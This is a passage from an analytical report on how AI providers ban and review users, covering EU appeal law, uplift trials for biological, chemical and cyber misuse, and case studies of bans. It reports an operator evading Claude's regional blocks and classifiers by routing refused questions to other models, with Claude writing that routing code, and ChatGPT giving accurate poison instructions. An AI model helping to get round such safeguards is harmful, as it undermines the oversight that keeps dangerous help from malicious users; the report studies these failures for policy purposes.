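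#### Which parts of a chatbot the law reaches

These duties fit features where users publish something, such as OpenAI's developer forum or its store of customised chatbots. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't fit the definition of an online platform well, because the user isn't publishing anything. A chatbot that stores conversations might count as a hosting service, in which case the user would be entitled to reasons for a ban but not to out-of-court dispute settlement.

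OpenAI appears to apply the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) fairly broadly. Its 2024 report covers ChatGPT accounts closed over content, and its letter about 2025 says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the DSA's complaints system. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the law's scope. The report describes blocking illegal links in search results and taking action against accounts, but its overview doesn't list all the features covered. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits out-of-court settlement to certain services classed as online platforms.

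On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and also searches the web. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature. Anthropic said its own number for the six months to October 2025 was well below the threshold.

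From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, reduce them and submit to independent audits. These duties don't give banned users a new right of appeal, because the DSA's articles on complaints and out-of-court settlement apply to online platforms and don't mention search engines. It is also unclear how far the designation covers ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

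The designation may still produce better statistics. Vetted researchers will be able to request data about systemic risks, which include harm to fundamental rights. A researcher could argue that wrongful bans threaten freedom of expression and information, and ask for the numbers OpenAI doesn't publish.

#### Where a banned user could go

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies. None names ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini among the services it covers, though some define their remit by subject, not company. A Hungarian body takes all types of disputes, but only in Hungarian. A Slovak body takes disputes in Slovak, Czech and English about violations of online platforms' terms. A banned student could try one of them, but the provider might reply that a private chat is not an online platform.

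Formal rights can also fail in practice. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's EU reporting form. According to CCDH, OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of them. The test doesn't show how OpenAI handles appeals, but it is a reason to check whether complaints submitted through a form get a response.

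### Reversal rates on social media

Social media companies have sanctioned accounts for much longer, and outsiders can review some of their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre, one of the nine certified bodies, checks whether a platform followed its own rules.

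| Decisions reviewed | Reviewer | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans appealed, July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 3.3% |
| Anthropic bans appealed, January–June 2026 | Anthropic | 10.6% |
| Social media account suspensions | Appeals Centre Europe | 35% |
| Social media posts removed | Appeals Centre Europe | 52% |
| All social media disputes where the centre saw the content | Appeals Centre Europe | 59% |

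The last row includes cases where users wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. Account suspensions are the closest comparison to an AI ban, and the centre reversed about a third of those it could review. In a case from Romania, TikTok had suspended an account for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended removing the strike, which TikTok did. In a case from the Netherlands, the centre upheld a suspension over a post praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment.

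The 35 percent figure is an unreliable estimate of the share of AI bans that are wrong. It comes from fewer than 150 cases, so chance alone could easily move it by eight points in either direction. Users also chose to bring these disputes, and those who feel most wronged are probably the most likely to do so.

A larger problem is that platforms rarely supplied the evidence. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, including over 4,600 about Facebook and Instagram, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. If platforms mostly supply content when they are confident of winning, the 35 percent figure is too low. If they struggle to find the content in complicated cases, the figure could be too high or too low.

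When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 cases, or 72 percent of its decisions. Counting these as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59 to 88 percent, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) said that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions went against the platform, but this older figure probably includes defaults too.

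Winning a case at the centre may not restore an account, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. It also doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms follow them. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, about five times OpenAI's target when both are counted in calendar days.

Bans by AI providers would be harder for such a body to review. The centre asks for the last piece of content that led to a suspension, which works when the cause was one offensive post. An AI provider may have acted on a pattern across weeks of private conversations, none of which would justify a ban alone. An outside reviewer would need the whole record, and the user would have to agree to share it, which would probably be worthwhile for a wrongly banned student.

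### Demands for human review

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta had announced in March that AI would handle more of the bans and appeals. In one case the article describes, Meta accused Camille Hanson's English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers, of fraud and deception. Meta rejected an appeal a week later and ruled out another review.

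Meta replied that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. It also said that its older tools had made the five bans that journalists asked about. If the comparison is fair, replacing the software with people would lead to more wrongful bans. But Meta hasn't published how many mistakes its staff make, so readers can't work out how many the software makes. Making fewer mistakes on average also doesn't show that the software is good at correcting its own.

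The best reason for human review is that a person can consider evidence the first decision ignored. Hackers took over accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Identity documents and complaints achieved nothing until journalists intervened. Software that rechecks the offending posts will produce the same result every time, but a reviewer who looks at the login history might decide differently.

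Human review of appeals is affordable for a large AI company. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in early 2026 would have taken about 66,000 hours to review, the work of roughly 70 full-time staff for six months. Reviewing each of the 11.4 million bans before it took effect would have required about 2,000 people over the same period. A sensible compromise would be to let software close obviously fake accounts and have a person confirm every ban based on what a user asked.

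#### How much to explain

The main argument against giving detailed reasons for a ban is that they help abusers. If a provider tells a would-be poisoner which phrases and signals led to it, the person can avoid them on the next account. OpenAI doesn't make this argument on its enforcement pages, but Anthropic used similar reasoning when it hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users.

The argument justifies keeping thresholds and detection methods secret. It is a much weaker reason to tell users nothing, because a provider can name the rule and identify the conversation without revealing how it was found. The DSA takes roughly this approach, requiring companies to tell users the facts and the rule behind a decision, except when the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial.

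The innocent student can't guess the cause of the ban, but a notice naming the conversation about nerve signals would let the student respond with a lecture handout. Even a short explanation of a ban would tell a malicious user something, though a user banned over one obvious request can usually guess the cause anyway. There may be good reason to delay the explanation when the police are investigating.

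## What controlled trials say about uplift

The value of a refusal and the extra harm that a ban averts (B) both depend heavily on counterfactual uplift. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure uplift in controlled trials, where some people get an AI system and others don't.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and an AI system. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the AI. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able, so a large difference in their scores probably comes from the AI.

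People in the internet-only group can look up anything a search engine will find, so public facts from an AI system add to the measured uplift only by saving time. If the task were to explain how botulinum toxin blocks nerve signals, both groups would presumably get full marks, and the uplift would be zero.

Small trials often produce differences by chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A result that isn't significant may mean that the AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect the difference it made.

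The first trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, summarises two from 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and reported at most a mild, non-significant improvement in the accuracy of their plans for biological threats. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. Both trials used models that are now several generations old.

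Developers were slow to follow up. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only at Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people. Most of the useful evidence is more recent.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Seventy-seven could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched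 off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person is meaningless, but it is not the large advantage from AI that many had feared.

The AI group did better on some of the smaller measures. In the trial, 69 percent of participants succeeded in growing cells with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, and that difference was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

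Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice had a 10 percent chance of success with the internet alone, AI would raise it to about 14 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be between 7 and 26 percent.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

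The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. The models could give good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but they often gave wrong answers when a task required choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

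### Novices at a computer

Before that trial, it was reasonable to expect more uplift. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It was not yet known whether a novice could put such knowledge to use.

AI clearly helped novices with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did longer programming tasks, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours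 for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent range from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers was about 3.4 times as high with AI. On a hard virology test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

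One exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave all participants the published paper it was based on. Novices with AI scored 53 percent and those without it 58 percent, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the AI's advantage, since nobody had to find it. They are cautious about this result because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. If they are right, some of the uplift on other tasks came from help finding the right public source, which a novice may struggle to do alone even when the source is free to read.

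AI's help in correcting mistakes may matter more than the facts it supplies. The researchers used AI to classify participants' written answers and estimated that access to AI increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, with a very wide range of 6 to 67 points. However, when asked what had been most useful, participants mentioned explanations and finding information more often than help with mistakes.

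### Plans that nobody carried out

Planning an attack takes much more than answering biology questions. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning directly in a trial led by researchers at Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attackers. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

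Some participants wrote a plan with an unreleased model, and others wrote one using only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Gupta and colleagues called the uplift material only if AI improved some measure of quality in both writing and revising. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's scale. Requiring improvement in both tasks was sensible because no group revised its plans without AI, and people may well improve a plan on a second day anyway.

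Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's in 69 percent of cases for chemical weapons, 68 percent for radiological, 26 percent for nuclear and 19 percent for biological. In chemistry, the instruction was often as good as an expert's but did not materially improve people's plans over what they could produce from public sources. A provider that counts expert-sounding answers could easily overestimate how much harm its refusals prevent.

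Before wider release, the developer retrained the model on the problems the trial had revealed and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The trial's main weakness, which is unavoidable, is that nobody carried out the plans, so experts could only guess at their chances of success.

Hacking is easier to test because participants can attack practice systems. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 people of varying skill, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of them could use AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. RAND reported "limited evidence of uplift". Models have since become much better at hacking, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

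### People with doctorates

Anthropic's trials focus on trained biologists and chemists. In a trial described in its April 2026 safety report, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The procedure had already been published, so the trial tested how well people could assemble public knowledge. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

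Twelve biologists using Claude Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols. Ten biologists using an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic says a perfect protocol would still be hard to carry out.

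| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computer tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Material uplift in one field of four |
| RAND | 157 people of varying skill | Hacking challenges | Limited evidence of uplift |
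| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | Written protocol | Fewer critical failures with the newest model, but no complete protocol |

### Why the results differ

The two trials of biology novices used similar models from mid-2025 but had very different results. The obvious explanation is that the tasks differed. A chatbot can supply most of a written answer, but people in a laboratory still have to keep samples sterile, judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and notice mistakes themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so in some of the written tasks the novices' involvement made the results worse.

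Expertise also affects how much a person gets from the same model. A biologist may see that a suggested quantity is absurd, but a novice will probably use it and lose a week. In a later safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Trials with novices could therefore miss much of the uplift that trained people get.

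The effect of the model's age is harder to isolate. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6, which suggests progress, but people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using 4.6. The groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, so the order of the two older models may mean nothing. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

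Some trials switched off safeguards and others left them on. Trials without safeguards show the most help that refusals could withhold. If a provider had refused every request from the AI group in the laboratory trial, that group would have had only the internet. Refusals could therefore have reduced novices' success by no more than the uplift, which was too small for the trial to detect in the core tasks.

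Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards on, and 89.6 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with them. The researchers conclude that current safeguards barely hinder dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, and a person who openly asks for help with a weapon would probably meet more resistance. The result is more consistent with the classifier tests described earlier, in which filters often missed danger that wasn't obvious from the wording.

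They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Such answers would have the same drawback as Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because a student flagged by mistake would learn false pharmacology without knowing it.

### How Anthropic judged Fable 5

In August 2026, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, which it defined as giving the person capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The company was particularly concerned about sophisticated attackers, including states with weapons programmes, who can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

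The detailed assessment from June is more hesitant. It covers two thresholds for Mythos 5, the version of the same underlying model with looser safeguards. The first is whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found this hard to say with full confidence, so it treated the model as though it could. The second is whether the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and make them more likely to succeed.

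Several exercises contributed to these judgements. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet, and Anthropic reported significant uplift. In another, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, developed catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

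The strongest evidence of expert-level ability came from an exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

These results are striking, but the groups were very small. If all six teams had been equally good, general biologists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure what the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

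Ratings by individual experts can vary even more. Anthropic asks them to score uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

Outsiders have criticised how developers reach such conclusions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become too easy for AI systems. A test that every new model passes can't show whether the latest one is more dangerous. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier Anthropic assessment for relying on experts' judgement without a control group or a statistical threshold set in advance. They also cite a finding from the work behind STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, that no company's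 model report met the standard's criteria for chemistry and biology.

The choice of baseline also complicates using these judgements to evaluate sanctions. In its April assessment, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This is reasonable for estimating how much AI as a whole has increased the danger, but someone Anthropic bans today can still use other current tools, including other companies' models. Uplift over 2023 tools will therefore overstate what the ban takes away.

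These trial results do not prove that Anthropic is wrong about Fable 5. Nobody can test a catastrophic weapon in a trial, and a company that waited for conclusive evidence might act too late. But when the evidence is this uncertain, restricting the model's answers is easier to justify than closing accounts.

### From access to sanctions

These trials compared people who had an AI system with people who didn't. None compared refusals with bans, so any conclusion about the two sanctions is an inference. Amazon's repeat test, in which retraining and stronger filters brought uplift back below the threshold, comes closest to testing a sanction. It suggests refusals can remove some uplift, but the test didn't measure the effect of bans.

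The trial results are easy to apply to a question about a single textbook fact, such as how botulinum toxin blocks nerve signals. The internet-only group always has access to such facts, which score 0 on Anthropic's scale, so the trials give no reason to refuse a student's question about one, let alone ban the student.

A published detail that is decisive but hard to find is a more difficult case. Zhang and colleagues' exception suggests that locating the right paper can be much of what AI contributes, so the fact that a detail is public is not always enough reason to provide it. A refusal works well here because all the value lies in one answer.

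In a long project, however, a ban could remove much more help than a single refusal. In the laboratory trial, people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions, for a total of roughly 850 prompts each. If a malicious user worked the same way, one refusal would remove about one answer in 850. A ban after ten of the 39 sessions would remove about three-quarters of the help from that account, including the troubleshooting a novice needs once things go wrong.

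A ban would also deny a dangerous user the help that no sensible provider would refuse to everyone, and this is a better argument for bans than the danger of individual facts. AI's clearest benefit in the laboratory was in growing cells, an ordinary skill in biology. A classifier that blocked questions about it would obstruct students and researchers. If a provider has strong evidence that a user intends to hurt people, closing the account is the only way to stop helping that person with ordinary steps while continuing to help everyone else.

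Still, the same trial gives reasons to doubt that a ban would hinder a novice much. People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. A banned user could also still use YouTube, which participants found more helpful than any single AI model.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI makes a malicious novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed, which is the trial's central estimate for a typical task. Taking AI away at the start would remove about 30 percent of the risk from that person (0.42 / 1.42). If nine out of ten banned users found equally good help elsewhere, the average reduction would be 3 percent, and refusals would have achieved part of that anyway. The earlier catastrophe example assumed that a ban would remove 1 percent of the risk, which looks plausible for a novice. But the trial's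 results are also consistent with no uplift, and a whole attack involves much more than one laboratory task.

Uplift could be higher for experts. Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model on scientific tasks. The people a ban might deprive of the most help are also among the hardest to distinguish from legitimate specialists, so verified access is more promising here than banning users more readily.

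Researchers could test account bans and single refusals directly with harmless stand-in tasks. They could give every participant an AI system, close some accounts partway through, and refuse only selected requests from the rest. Both groups would need access to other models, as banned users have in real life.

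## What individual bans show

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest substitute is the record of people whom providers have banned. Four sets of cases are public in enough detail to be useful. They come from a newspaper's interviews with insiders, a provider's report, lawsuits, and complaints on a user forum.

### Accurate answers about poisons

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons.

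ChatGPT answered some of them. Experts in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees said that even a high-school biology student could have followed some of the instructions, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI then closed the accounts but told no authorities. (The Decoder writes that it "suspended" them, while Pearl writes that it banned them. The difference matters, since a suspended user may get the account back.)

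The bans therefore came too late to prevent those answers. They might still have disrupted a biological-weapons project, which would probably need weeks or months of further questions, but a poisoner may need much less. Since most of the requests were about poisons, some of these users could have had all the information they wanted before anyone closed their accounts.

How much they gained is uncertain. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and gives the example of Boko Haram fighters who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping. A good motocross manual would probably have helped them just as much. But the Journal describes ChatGPT as giving its instructions patiently and at a beginner's level, help that a technical book doesn't offer. However, the experts were judging only text, and an accurate recipe doesn't guarantee a working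 poison. In the laboratory trial described earlier, few novices finished the core tasks even with AI.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, refers to "hundreds of millions of users" in a letter to the Canadian government. Hundreds of askers among that many users is roughly one in a million. That matches the lowest base rate in the earlier table, where fewer than 2 percent of flags were correct even after a reviewer confirmed them.

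It would be unfair to judge these bans by that figure, because the imaginary reviewer had a noisy score to check, while OpenAI's staff could apparently read explicit requests for instructions. Still, some people who type such requests don't mean to poison anyone. They may be testing the system, curious, or writing a crime novel. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that other AI companies have received similar requests, and that it is unclear whether the users had malicious intent or were stress-testing the chatbots. A refusal would have been a better response than a ban, whether the user was a poisoner or a novelist.

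#### Why the refusals failed

The Decoder's summary offers part of an explanation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because that would obstruct health researchers.

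The executives had a point, as Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 showed from the opposite direction a year later. But when a company loosens refusals, it has to rely more on bans. OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The reported events fit the second claim better than the first. OpenAI identified the users, but only after its model had answered some of them.

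OpenAI also said that it refers such requests to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. No US federal law requires this. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. A model giving out accurate poison recipes might well count as an incident, but it's less clear that the bill would require a company to name the person who asked.

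AI industry leaders have also urged Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would do nothing about most poisons, but it could stop someone from making an engineered pathogen when neither a refusal nor a ban had stopped them, wherever they had found the instructions.

### Scientists whom Anthropic banned

The people in the second set of cases were mostly professionals, and the evidence about them comes from the provider, Anthropic. Its report on misuse of its models, published on 10 September 2026, includes five cases of researchers who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

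Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It describes the people involved as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". In every case, someone had bypassed the controls that block Claude in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What happened to the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | Banned in May 2026; the operator returned within days |
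| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, leaving the weakest ones | Banned |
| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Let it through | Banned; a reseller had shared the account among customers |
| A collection of venom components for drug design | Largely let it through | Banned in May 2026 under location rules |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Largely let it through | Banned in May 2026 under location rules |

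The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* fits the first case and part of the second. In the other three cases, the safeguards allowed the work.

#### Blocked, banned and back within days

The chikungunya case comes closest to directly comparing account bans with single refusals. Chikungunya is a virus carried by mosquitoes that causes fever and severe pain. A user asked Claude to help write a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can contribute to vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

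The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so the refusal worked. Anthropic investigated anyway, because the application appeared to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

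Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform again through new subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through other companies.

Claude wrote much of the code that steered sensitive questions to other models, because the operator had described the task in innocuous terms. It also helped edit later documents that described the virus research in milder terms than before. The project had got nothing from Claude in May, when the classifier blocked its requests, but it got some help after the ban, though not because of it.

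Clymer and colleagues propose judging a ban by the delay it causes, which for the ban on the operator was a few days. The investigation was more valuable because it alerted other companies to a platform that was sending them the questions Claude refused, and told governments something about the research. Anthropic could have shared this information if it had only refused the requests and not banned the operator, but it would then have knowingly kept serving people who were breaking its rules.

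Anthropic learned more about the platform from what the operator did after returning, which also complicates the common argument that bans end a provider's chance to watch a suspect. But it could do this only because it recognised the operator again, and it can't count on doing so every time.

#### Confined to weaker models

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks for a project on how highly pathogenic strains adapt to mammals and cause disease beyond the lungs and airways. That knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous one.

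Because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then Claude Haiku 4.5. The result was similar to a fallback, except that the researcher chose the weaker models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided limited uplift, mainly "clerical assistance" with analysing data and planning studies. Planning a study is not obviously clerical work, though neither model can do expert-level biology research.

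This result is more encouraging for refusals than the chikungunya case is for bans. The classifiers reduced the quality of the help for weeks before anybody at Anthropic knew about the researcher. If the researcher had been working on a vaccine in a supported country, they would have lost only some convenience and perhaps some quality because of the mistake.

#### Let through by design

In the poxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The project's stated aim was to identify genes that the viruses use to shut down immune defences and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus. The classifier let the work through because of that aim. As Anthropic points out, knowing what such a gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen its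 function.

The grant writer was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. Closing the reseller's account would have cut off all of them, including people who had never asked about a virus. It also shows how badly an account's history can describe a person. Software looking for a pattern of escalation in this account could have combined one customer's virology with another's questions about shipping and a third's about explosives. (Anthropic doesn't report the other customers' questions; these are only possibilities.)

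The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins that can't spread from person to person. In one, a researcher built a collection of venom components and software to optimise them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But some of the molecules act on targets linked to paralysis, and the software could in principle optimise those molecules too.

The other researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, and told it to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague. That instruction looks suspicious, but it could also be how a scientist treats unpublished or confidential work, and the text of the request isn't enough to tell which.

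Anthropic says the classifier largely did not intervene in these two projects because the company built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts exploring new compounds. The company concludes that where nobody can reliably tell a user's intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It says the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is verified access, supported by account and institutional information and enough stored data to identify misuse.

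The first part of that conclusion is well supported. A painkiller researcher and a weapons researcher could submit the same request about the same venom, and even a perfect reader could not tell them apart from the text. The second part deserves more caution, partly because Anthropic already sells verified access and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its own historical example also suggests that verification can fail. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An honest scientist in such a programme would pass an interview about intentions, so only information about the institution would help.

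Anthropic also observes that users who openly state a wish to do harm are often unsophisticated, while capable people can keep every request plausible. In terms of the earlier rule, p is highest for the least skilled people, and a provider can be much less sure about those who would gain the most from a powerful model. Strong evidence for a ban therefore tends to appear in cases where the catastrophic part of B is small. An unskilled person can still kill someone, which is reason enough to act on an openly stated plan.

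#### Banned for where they were

Anthropic banned the toxin and venom researchers for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it didn't have to decide whether their research had a harmful purpose. Applying a location rule is much easier than judging intent, and the bans were correct in the narrow sense that the users had broken the rule.

But a location rule applies to harmless research as much as to dangerous research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If the venom researcher had lived in a supported country, Anthropic would have needed another reason for a ban, and the project it had observed had an explicit medical goal.

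These cases are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic bans people for asking sensitive questions, because they have little in common with that of a pharmacology student in Manchester or Chicago. They do suggest that bans work badly against organised resellers, who replace accounts as part of their business.

### What a ban left undone in Tumbler Ridge

The third case is a mass shooting by a person whom OpenAI had already banned. It shows that closing a dangerous user's account does not necessarily prevent violence. The case did not involve publicly documented science, so it can't show how a provider should treat questions about toxins.

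In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia. O'Leary explains that human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but didn't tell the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

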